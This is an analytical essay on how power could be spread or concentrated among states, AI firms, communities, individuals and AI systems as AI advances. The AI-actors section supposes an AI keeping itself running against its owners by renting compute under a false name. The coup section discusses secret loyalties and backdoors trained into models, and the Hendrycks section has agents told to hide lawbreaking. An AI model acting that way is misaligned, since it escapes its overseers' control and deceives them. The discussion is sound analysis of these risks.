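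China's share is particularly uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as lower-bound estimates because so little is public. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Only a large error would change the overall picture. If the United States really had 60 percent and China 25 percent, the effective number would be about 2.4.

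The measure's main weakness is that a share of computing power doesn't measure what its holder can do, and better data wouldn't fix this. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to pool their resources to build leading models. Suppose the European Union and every country in the remaining 5 percent did so. Their combined share would be 10 percent, and the sum of squares would rise to 0.595. The effective number would fall slightly, from 1.70 to 1.68, even if the partnership became a third actor able to develop advanced AI without American or Chinese permission.

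Whether it could do so is uncertain. Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They also rely on five European "gigafactories", due by 2027, with more than 100,000 chips each. Together, these would have at least 500,000 chips, which are likely to be better than the H100. But at the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory alone was using the equivalent of about a million H100s.

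The world's AI industry relies on Taiwan's TSMC, but Taiwan might not survive a Chinese attack without American help. France is in nearly the opposite position, with little computing power but its own nuclear weapons. The effective number of 1.7 is therefore a better guide to who can lead in AI than to who can resist the leader. Monteiro's list of nine nuclear-armed powers may be a better guide to who can resist, at least while AI can't defeat nuclear deterrence.

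### The case for firms

Governments used to pay for much of the research behind the technologies that made them powerful, including work on nuclear physics and the internet. Companies now pay for most AI research. Segal reports that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in nondefense AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in American AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. As a result, most of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and a few other companies. Officials often depend on those companies to tell them what the systems can do.

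The political scientist Ian Bremmer uses the term "technopolar" for a world in which technology companies rival states. Segal quotes his claim that these companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, where regulators have little reach. Segal adds that the companies could set technical standards before governments do, or cut a weaker state off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes.

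According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, two and a half times China's share. That lead does not make Google more likely than China to survive an attack by the United States, so share of computing power is an even poorer measure of independence for a company than for a state.

Bremmer's thesis is most convincing for small states. A government with no AI industry may need a company's permission to keep its hospitals or tax offices running, while losing that one customer may barely affect the company. The same company is in a much weaker position when its own government makes demands.

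The leading laboratories also depend on other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Anthropic also rents from SpaceX. Google and SpaceX develop rival models. A laboratory that relies on a competitor's data centers could lose the ability to run its AI if a few contracts end, even if that AI is better than anything most governments can build.

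### Whether competition prevents a monopoly

In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam calls concentration of power the greatest risk and denies that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several, as with water pipes. If he is right about the market, rivalry among companies that keep their weights secret already limits what any of them can charge or demand. If one company could instead outgrow all the others, the number of firms today would be a poor guide to the future.

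Abecassis and colleagues expect the opposite. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs little. The largest company can therefore spread its training costs over more customers, charge less and spend more on its next model.

Both views fit a market that only a few companies can afford to enter. Suppose the industry earns $200 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each company must spend $40 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five companies. If these figures rise to $400 billion and $120 billion the next year, it can support only three, even though it has doubled in size. Costs are rising about this fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, though a good part of that is for serving customers. Naam's conclusion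 therefore holds only as long as demand for AI grows about as fast as the cost of developing it.

The market is already quite concentrated. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan cites an estimate that three providers account for roughly 88 percent of American enterprises' use of language models through APIs, the interfaces that let one company's software send requests to another company's model. Even if the three had equal shares, the effective number of providers would be only about 3.9. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a company that advocates open weights, and the figure comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. But the estimate is consistent with the general impression that a handful of companies lead.

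The investor Saurabh Gupta is more relaxed. His *AI's Three-Body Problem* (2026) describes closed laboratories, open-weight models and companies that build applications as three forces, none of which can dictate the outcome. He expects competition to push prices down. But competition can keep prices low without making the competitors politically independent, since a government could still order all of them to shut down.

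*Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) argues more broadly that plural societies have been more resilient and freer than others, so anyone who would restrict access to AI needs extremely strong evidence. This is a reasonable starting point for most technologies, but when a technology might let someone seize power permanently, the strongest evidence could arrive too late to act on.

### When a laboratory refused

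The dispute between Anthropic and the US government is the clearest recent test of a company's independence. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes it in detail. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

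On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the company's restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) that the government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk.

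In August, the district court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. But a month later, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under another law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

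Anthropic showed that it could act without the government's permission, though the consequences were severe. It survived partly because it was protected by a court, which is part of the same state that was trying to punish it. An American laboratory's independence therefore rests on legal rights and is only as secure as the government's willingness to obey judges. Chinese laboratories probably have less room to refuse their government. Segal describes a comprehensive Chinese policy of "military-civil fusion", which speeds the transfer of technologies like AI to the armed forces.

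Neither side could easily do without the other. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. Yet soon after the ban, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. According to news reports the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use Mythos.

The case also shows that a laboratory's leverage comes from its ability to withhold its next model. Anthropic's restrictions were only terms in a contract. Once the Pentagon had a model on its own systems, the company couldn't see what people asked it, change it or turn it off. If capability doubles every four months, a government with a year-old model is using one an eighth as capable as the newest, so withholding new models is a serious threat. It is much less serious if a rival will sell the government something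 just as good.

A laboratory could improve its position by placing data centers in allied countries, as Forethought suggests. It could then run its models there if its own government turned against it. But the host governments would have authority over those data centers, and the laboratory's executives would still be subject to the law at home.

### Five firms under one government

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five leading American laboratories were using in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of H100 chips.

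| Laboratory | Computing power used | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16% |
| SpaceX | 615,000 | 10% |

The effective number of laboratories is 4.5. Epoch AI's estimates are uncertain, but the effective number is still about 3.6 if Google DeepMind's true figure is at the top of its range and the others are at the bottom of theirs. If we count governments instead, the number is one, because all five laboratories belong to American companies. Britain has some authority over DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but that authority would be hard to use against an American parent company.

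The right count depends on the danger. A business worried about prices, or about depending on one flawed model, should count laboratories. A foreign government that fears American domination should be less reassured that there are five, since Washington might direct them all. The Defense Production Act could allow this without any merger. If the government compelled all five to provide their best models on its terms, they could keep the same owners, staff and customers, but the number able to refuse would fall from five to none.

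### AI-enabled coups

How we count actors matters most in domestic politics. Someone who seizes power illegally normally needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse or warn others. In their 2025 paper *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing those people's work. A leader might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Developers might also build secret loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

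Counting states would not reveal such a coup. If a president or a laboratory's chief executive took over the United States, the country would still have about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, and the effective number of states would still be 1.7. But within the country, one person would hold power that had been spread among many people and institutions able to resist.

Having several competing AI laboratories offers good protection against a coup if the plotters run one of them, because the government can use the other companies' AI to discover the plot and defend itself. The protection is less certain if the plotter is the head of government, who may need only one willing supplier. If each laboratory had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing to help, a single laboratory would block the coup 80 percent of the time, but five laboratories would all refuse only 33 percent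 of the time (0.8⁵).

On the other hand, a laboratory that refuses can alert the public and give courts and legislators comparable AI. If one refusal could defeat the coup, five laboratories would stop it more than 99.9 percent of the time. The value of having many laboratories therefore depends on whether one refusal can defeat a coup or one accomplice is enough to carry it out. Speed favors the plotter, because warnings and court cases take time. Hegseth's remark about other vendors, made in a dispute unrelated to any coup, shows how readily a government can look for a more compliant supplier.

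A contract would not stop a plotter, since a laboratory can't enforce it after delivering the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to assist coups. The appeals court's majority was concerned that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly during important military operations, and that concern applies here too. A model that disobeys illegal orders has to judge which orders are illegal, and it may judge wrongly in a war.

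Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. The Pentagon argued that Claude might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The district court found nothing in the record to support this and noted that Anthropic couldn't alter a model after deployment. But a developer would build in a secret loyalty during training, so its inability to change the model later is only partly reassuring. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each model before they approve it, but these tests might miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. Having models from several laboratories check each other's work would help, as long as no single person or government had corrupted them all.

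## Communities, individuals and AI systems as the centers of power

A coup can leave the number of states and laboratories unchanged while everyone else loses the ability to resist. People who worry about this often want communities, or even individuals, to hold power of their own.

### Communities and polycentric governance

In a valley in one of the ten states, 20,000 people speak their own language and practice a religion that hardly anyone else follows. The national government works in the majority language, and companies have little to gain from serving so few customers. If schools, clinics and banks come to rely on AI that handles the valley's language badly, parents will have good reason to raise their children in the majority language. The valley's way of life could disappear without any official or company wanting that, and a count of states or firms would not show the loss.

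A community can prevent some of this by running its own AI. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people and used it to train a Māori speech-recognition model. It has refused to give the recordings to outside companies. A speech model costs far less to build than a leading general-purpose model, and the broadcaster still needs chips from abroad. But people who speak the language decide what the model is trained on and who may use their voices.

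The political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave the best-known account of how communities can govern themselves without being sovereign. In what she called a polycentric system, many bodies make decisions independently, often in overlapping areas, and none has the final say on everything. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule let villagers send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed over the winter. Ostrom found that such arrangements tend to last when the people who use a resource help write the rules, watch each other, punish first offenses lightly and can settle disputes cheaply. Outside governments also have to accept the users' right to make rules.

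By that last condition, most self-governing communities are not centers of power. The valley's council needs the national government's permission, at least tacit, and could not survive its hostility. Polycentric governance offers many places where people can live by different rules and copy what works elsewhere, which does more for plurality of values than for persistence.

Ostrom's findings may also carry over poorly to AI, because neighbors can't see someone misusing a model at home the way villagers in Törbel could count each other's cows. And communities can oppress their own members. If the valley's elders control the only AI tutor that speaks the local language, a young dissenter may have more to fear from them than from the national government.

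### Personal agents and defensive acceleration

That dissenter would be better off with an AI of her own. Duettmann hopes that personal AI agents will help people cooperate without a central authority. An agent could search constantly for people whose wants complement its owner's, negotiate with their agents, and help ensure that everyone keeps the agreement. Each of these steps now takes so much time and money that many worthwhile deals never happen. A group of 200 households contains 19,900 possible pairs. If it took an hour to find out whether a pair had anything to trade, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to check them all, but software agents might need only an afternoon.

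Enforcement is the hardest step. Duettmann draws on research by Andrew Critch and others on programs that can read each other's code. If two agents can each verify in advance how the other will respond, they may be able to cooperate where their owners would otherwise suspect a trick. This works best for promises the agents carry out themselves, such as releasing a payment on delivery. If a builder takes the money and never repairs the roof, the customer still needs a court, and therefore a state.

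Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, starts from people's need for protection. In a 2023 essay he proposed "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that make defense easier than attack, especially those people can use without relying on a central authority. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, more secure software and tools for checking claims online. Where defense is easy, small groups can survive without a powerful protector, as the Swiss did in their mountains.

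If this worked, it would bring individuals closer to being centers of power, but the protection would be uneven. An air filter stops a virus but not a police raid, and software that finds security flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Besides defensive measures, Buterin in 2025 supported giving international bodies the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency.

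### Capable people whom nobody needs

People may own excellent tools and still lose their influence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this "gradual disempowerment". As Jedlička (2026) recounts in *Why do we need social singularity?*, they expect it to happen as AI becomes more capable than human experts, without any AI system seizing control. In their scenario, AI replaces people's labor in the economy and then their decisions. AI-generated content changes the culture and may exploit people's weaknesses. Governments become efficient AI-run bureaucracies in which citizens have no effective say.

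Institutions today depend on people, so they have to take some account of what people want. If a government gets 80 percent of its revenue from taxing workers and half of them go on strike, it loses 40 percent of its revenue and will probably negotiate. Once AI does most of the work and the government taxes data centers instead, workers might provide only 10 percent of its revenue. The same strike would then cost it 5 percent, which it could ignore even if every striker had better AI than any company has today.

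This is a serious problem for Duettmann's proposal. An agent can make it easier to reach an agreement, but the other side must still want something the agent's owner can offer. People who own land or shares would have something to trade even without jobs. But property is only as secure as the courts and police that protect it, and those might no longer depend on the owners either.

Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, whereas people have often organized against technologies and the institutions that promoted them. He adds that people react to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail bring it down by withdrawing their money. The greatest upheaval might therefore come before AI has replaced most workers, simply because people expect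 it to.

Opposition seems likely, but its success depends on when it comes. A strike works while employers still need the strikers, so people who wait until the harm is obvious may have little left to withhold. Early resistance has a better chance of preserving their influence, though it could also be violent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Individuals may also have too much power to cause destruction. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A bomb actually takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but nobody knew that before physicists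 investigated, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing a crime, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have very diverse motives. These people include a few, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

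He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, or over 8,000 people worldwide. If only a handful of actors can cause a catastrophe, probably none of them belongs to the group, but if everyone can, some certainly do. Deterrence doesn't help, because these people accept punishment or death.

The main remedy Bostrom discusses for this danger is preventive policing. In an extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when someone behaves suspiciously. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. It would also end individual independence, since nobody could do much without the tacit permission of whoever ran the system, and it would be extremely useful to a leader planning a coup. Bostrom acknowledges that such surveillance has serious potential downsides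 but leaves them mostly undiscussed, and he considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

### How the number of actors affects the risk

The danger from wide access depends on how many actors can cause a catastrophe and how likely each is to do so. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a simple formula. If *E* actors each have a probability *P* per year of triggering a catastrophe, the chance of getting through *y* years safely is

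(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*).

If ten actors each have a 0.001 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the probability of a safe year is 0.999¹⁰, or 99 percent. With a million actors at one in a million each, it is 37 percent. Each actor in the larger group is a thousand times less dangerous, but there are 100,000 times as many of them. The probability of ten safe years in a row is 90 percent with the ten actors and about 0.005 percent with the million. To be as safe as the ten, the million would each need a yearly chance of one in a hundred million.

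Sotos counted nearly 180,000 people who each published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, civilization would have an even chance of lasting 3.8 years. This is a warning about how small risks accumulate, not a forecast, because no one has shown that so many people could make such a plague or that the odds are one in a million.

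The formula assumes that actors behave independently, that a single actor can cause a catastrophe, and that nobody can stop an attempt once it begins. The table changes these assumptions one at a time for the million actors.

| Assumption | Chance of a safe year |
|---|---|
| Independent actors, one is enough, no defense | 37% |
| Even odds that the method works for nobody; otherwise each actor's risk doubles | 57% |
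| A catastrophe takes at least three successful attempts in one year | 92% |
| Defenders stop 90% of attempts | 90% |
| Defenders stop 99% of attempts | 99% |

The average risk per actor is the same in both rows, but in the second row the actors succeed or fail together, so more years are entirely safe. Differences between people can have the opposite effect. If one person is certain to act and the other 999,999 never would, the average risk is still one in a million, but there is no chance of a safe year.

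The benefit of having fewer dangerous actors also depends on how close the world is to the threshold. If half of the million lost the ability or the will to act, the chance of a safe year would rise from 37 to 61 percent. But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce this kind of risk by only about 5 or 10 percent, because he is averaging over technologies that differ enormously in destructiveness. If a single success is enough to cause the catastrophe and 100 people would otherwise succeed each year, stopping 50 of them saves nobody.

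Defenders can make a large difference, and many of them need capable AI to do so. Suppose that 10,000 people could misuse a model under restricted access, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and that defenders stop half of the attempts. The yearly risk is about 0.5 percent. If everyone gets the model and the number of potential attackers rises to a million, defenders have to stop 99.5 percent of attempts to keep the risk at that level. Wider access makes the world safer only if it reduces the share of attempts that succeed by a larger factor than it increases the number of people who might try.

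Whether defenders can respond in time depends on the attack. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to all its customers. Stopping an engineered virus requires people to detect the outbreak, identify the virus, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before too many people are infected. Sotos points out that each new attack may need a different defense. Bostrom therefore wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, and Buterin largely agrees. Giving defenders a capability some months before everyone else could help with software, but it would help much less against a virus if building vaccine factories takes years.

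### Attacks with AI agents in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks provide some evidence of what happens when many people have capable AI. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organizations in several sectors reported attacks with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security professionals designed to test defenses by attacking them. Criminals now combine it with cheap open models, or with access to closed models they buy from illegal resellers. The attacks have become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that they exploit no new weaknesses and that the tools give the typical attacker no new capability.

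Japan's figures suggest how quickly the volume of attacks can grow. According to the data regulator's count in Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), companies reported 830 incidents of unauthorized access to personal information in the first 16 days of October. That is about 52 a day, compared with 10 a day in September. They reported 1,256 in the entire previous fiscal year. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that AI tools powered many of the attacks. Since April, the leaks have affected a cumulative 260 million people. This total is about twice Japan's population because many people's data leaked more than once.

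The surge in reports may exaggerate the surge in attacks. When hackers break into a contractor that stores data for a hundred companies, all hundred may have to report it, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that this has become common. The regulator's figures also don't show which attackers used AI. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so the true total is probably higher.

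Together, the British and Japanese reports are good evidence that cheap AI agents lead to more frequent harm. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. This fits the autumn's events, since people who already wanted to steal data could now do it more often.

The evidence about catastrophic harm is much weaker. Six of the Japanese leaks each exposed more than ten million people's data, which is serious but far below Bostrom's threshold. Thieves and extortionists also want a working economy to profit from, so their behavior is little evidence of what people who want to destroy it would do. The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove much either, because even in the worked example with a million actors, more than a third of years would pass without one.

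Attackers may soon be able to do more damage. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and blames years of cheap technology for leaving organizations exposed. On December 1, a week after describing familiar weaknesses, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says that progress in frontier models has changed the risk for every organization. An attack that shut down a country's power grid for weeks could kill many people, but it would have to spread much further or last much longer to devastate civilization.

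### AI systems as actors

In all of this, people decide what the AI is for. The lag-attack-defense model instead treated AI systems as the actors, and Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some existing systems already count as actors. They describe AI as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. In their view, something is an actor if others have to organize their behavior around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. A system that screens job applicants can meet this test without being conscious, just as a corporation can. A market can't, because no identifiable entity within it makes the decisions.

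An employer's AI screening system falls well short of being a center of power, because the employer can replace it and it could not run for a day without the employer's computers and electricity. To be independent, an AI system would have to keep running against its owners' wishes, perhaps by earning money and renting computers under a false name.

An AI system can also become hard to remove without resisting, if an organization comes to depend on it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that organizations redesign their procedures around AI, and that staff develop expertise in working with it. If the staff also forget how to work without it, managers may keep a system they distrust because switching it off would bring the organization to a halt.

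*The Digital Gorilla* recommends a polycentric arrangement in which people, states, enterprises and AI systems all check each other. It assumes a liberal democracy in which people still have power. Checks among AI systems alone would be very different. Suppose ten AI systems each control 9.5 percent of the world economy and humanity as a whole controls the remaining 5 percent. The effective number of actors is nearly 11, so power is widely dispersed by this measure, and no AI system can dominate the rest. Yet people might be unable to change a law or refuse an order, and someone who valued many centers of power as a protection against tyranny would gain nothing from this balance.

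People might still survive in a coalition with some of the AI systems, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope. But small states usually bring something to a coalition, such as a port or an army, and gradual disempowerment would leave people with less and less to offer. They would then depend on some of the systems being aligned well enough to care about them. Even that might not be enough if the other systems found it easier to divide the world by agreement than to compete.

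AI actors also make the risk in a vulnerable world harder to calculate. Sotos notes that machines able to end civilization belong in the count of actors. But a million copies of one model have the same flaws, so the risk from them may be closer to one in a million than to the 63 percent for a million independent actors. Their shared flaws would also make them poor guards against each other. Models from different developers would be better guards, but each would add its own chance of starting a catastrophe.

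## Whether one kind of stability brings the others

The ten states survived thirty wars, so persistence doesn't guarantee peace. Persistence, peace and plurality of values might still usually occur together, or an increase in one might tend to reduce another.

### Whether peace needs a dominant power

Peace helps independent centers of power survive, since conquest is the quickest way to eliminate one. Hardly any country has disappeared through conquest since 1945, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. But states can lose their independence without a war, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990.

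It is less clear that many centers of power can keep the peace indefinitely. Bertrand Russell thought they could not once they had atomic weapons. McMaster University's *The Bomb and Civilization* recounts that in 1945 he considered two routes to world government and dismissed both. One was a treaty requiring all nations to give up their power, and the other was for the United States to seize control while it alone had the bomb. He hoped instead that the next world war would leave one power strong enough for "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe". A few years later, in his essay *The Future of Mankind*, he predicted that by 2000, barring some great surprise, people would have died out, sunk into barbarism, or accepted a world government that alone controlled the deadliest weapons.

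None of this happened, as the online magazine UnHerd (2021) pointed out. Russell had expected war once the Soviet Union built up a large stock of atomic bombs. Instead, leaders on both sides came to believe that nobody could win a nuclear war, and nobody invented a reliable defense against missiles. By 2000 only one superpower remained, but it could not take away Russia's or China's nuclear weapons.

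His argument has returned in the debate over AI. If hostile powers keep improving their AI for centuries, their rivalry can last only if nobody ever gains a decisive strategic advantage, or if everyone who gains one declines to use it. Both seem unlikely over a long enough period. But a world government would also have to avoid collapse for just as long. The argument supports a single power only if its risk of collapse is lower than the risk that a balance among rivals will end, or if its risk of collapse keeps shrinking, as it might once AI enforces its constitution.

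A single government doesn't rule out mass killing. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 took place within one empire, China, and killed perhaps 20 million people. A world government could have civil wars like that.

Getting to a single power may require a war, since threatening one keeps the peace only if the other side gives in. According to Perkins (1994), Russell hoped after 1945 that the United States could use its nuclear monopoly to make the Soviet Union accept international controls under threat of war.

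Suppose a world of many powers has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic war each year, and a world with one dominant power has a 0.1 percent chance. Suppose also that an attempt to become dominant has a 20 percent chance of causing such a war and otherwise succeeds. The attempt reduces the risk only if the dominance lasts about 25 years or more. If it lasts a century, the chance of avoiding such a war in that time is 72 percent with the attempt and 37 percent without it. The case for a single power will therefore seem stronger to people who care mostly about the distant future than to those who care mostly about the next two decades.

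### Wars under American dominance

The years after the Cold War are the closest thing to a test of whether one kind of stability brings the others. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance was both durable and peaceful. No state could hope to challenge the United States, which removed the kind of contest for world leadership that had led to earlier wars. The United States also had the means and the motive to calm quarrels among other states, and most of them would rather side with it than face the consequences of resisting. He thought the main danger was that the United States would withdraw from world affairs.

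Monteiro thinks such dominance encourages other kinds of war. A weak state threatened by one great power can often turn to another for protection, but when there is only one great power, a weak state that opposes it has no such protector. Because of the commitment problem, the leader can't credibly promise to remain satisfied with the status quo, so the weak state has reason to arm and the leader has reason to stop it. A weak state may also misjudge which small changes the leader will tolerate. And if the leader withdraws, as Wohlforth feared, the next most powerful states are free to fight each other.

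Monteiro's figures on wars between states seem to support him. The last column of this table converts his counts into wars per decade.

| Period | Great powers | Share of great-power years at war | Wars involving a great power | Such wars per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | Several | 18% | 33 | 2.5 |
| 1946–1989 | Two | 16% | 3 | 0.7 |
| 1990–2011 | One | 59% | 4 | 1.8 |

The share of years that great powers spent at war was more than three times as high under American dominance as in either earlier period. But that measure depends on how many great powers there are. Before 1945 there were about six at a time, so a year in which one fought and five stayed at peace counted as only one-sixth at war. When there is only one great power, any year it fights counts in full. There were fewer wars involving a great power per decade under American dominance than before 1945, though more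 than during the Cold War. Each of the two later periods had only three or four such wars, so one more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

In a review of the article, Wohlforth (2012) calls the measure a "very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He argues that the period after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern state system began, whether one counts wars, deaths or a person's chance of dying in organized violence. More than 90 percent of the casualties and costs of America's wars came from its long campaigns against insurgents in those two countries. Wohlforth doubts that a theory about the incentives of states can explain such campaigns.

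If peace means no large-scale war among centers of power, Wohlforth is right about those two decades. Iraq and Afghanistan weren't centers of power because they could not survive American hostility, so this definition excludes the wars there, however much the people living there suffered. It is harder to show that American dominance caused the peace, because the strongest states had already gone more than three decades without a major war between them when the Soviet Union collapsed.

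The political scientist John Mueller (2020), in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, credits a growing aversion to international war instead, and thinks order could survive without American military power. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a problem for his view, because it shows that aversion to war is far from universal. It is less of a problem for Wohlforth, who acknowledged in 1999 that his argument was weaker for conflicts between a second-rank power and a lesser state without close ties to the United States.

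American dominance was also incomplete, and weak states could arm because the United States could not see or control everything they did. In *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro concludes that American dominance could last if the United States stays militarily engaged and accommodates China's economic growth, but that this strategy will often lead it into war. A country whose AI could watch every laboratory and disable any weapon might fight less, because nobody could resist it. Incomplete dominance may therefore lead to more war than either a balance of power or complete control, and anyone seeking complete control would probably have incomplete dominance first.

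### How competition wears away values

Rivalry among independent states has often protected minority views. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 Protestants fled. Brandenburg, England and the Dutch Republic took in many of them, partly because they wanted skilled workers.

But rulers in the same rivalry may lose ground if they pursue any value that doesn't help them compete. Scott Alexander makes this argument in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Once one competitor gains an edge by giving up something they all value, the others have to give it up too or lose their place. They end up as evenly matched as before, but "the sacrificed value is gone forever" (quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*). Every competitor may see that they would all be better off holding back, but none can safely do so alone.

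Hendrycks (2023) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection operates wherever variants differ in how well they spread and pass on their traits. In his example, some companies tell their AI agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable, and other companies copy it. The effect of selection depends on the number of generations, and developers can produce new generations of AI far faster than animals reproduce. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AI, less altruistic systems will outcompete it.

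Values can also drift without selection, as AI systems learn from each other and revise their opinions. Random drift will probably take the systems away from what their designers wanted, since there are many more ways to depart from a set of values than to keep to it. But groups that drift separately will tend to grow more different from each other. Selection is a greater threat to plurality because it pushes all groups in the same direction.

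Suppose two groups each start with half of the world's resources and produce a yearly surplus of 20 percent. The first spends a tenth of its surplus on things it values for their own sake, such as art or care for the old, and invests the rest, so it grows by 18 percent a year. The second invests its whole surplus and grows by 20 percent. After *t* years, the second group is (1.20/1.18)^*t* times as large as the first. The table shows how much of the world's resources the first group would still hold at this rate and two others.

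| Yearly surplus | First group's share after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 45% |
| 20% | 30% | 16% |
| 100% | 7% | 0.6% |

When an economy produces little surplus, a group can live by its values for a century and lose little of its share. If the economy can double every year, a group that lives the same way loses nearly all of its share. Many people expect AI to speed up growth, so values that barely reduce a group's share today could reduce it greatly.

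### Why costly values might survive

Even with a smaller share, the first group would be about 15 million times as rich after a century of 18 percent growth a year as when it started. It would be in danger only if the second group could use its larger size to take what the first has, which depends on how easy defense is. Growth this fast also can't last a century on one planet. If both groups ran out of land and energy and stopped growing after 20 years, the first would still have 42 percent of the total. Expansion into space could let them keep growing for much longer.

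The example also assumes that spending on values brings no return. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that niceness can win if people are even slightly unselfish, say 95 percent selfish instead of 100. If outsiders dislike the second group's ruthlessness and boycott it, reducing its surplus by a tenth, both groups grow by 18 percent and the first keeps its half. A reputation for honesty could also help the first group. If it attracted enough trade to raise the group's surplus from 20 to 22.3 percent, the group would grow slightly faster than its rival.

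The rewards for cooperating depend on people knowing who deserves them, and an agent told not to get caught will try to hide its lawbreaking. Agents also gain most from cooperating with partners who have something to offer, and many people may have nothing to offer once AI does most of the work. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms that foster human altruism may fail with AI.

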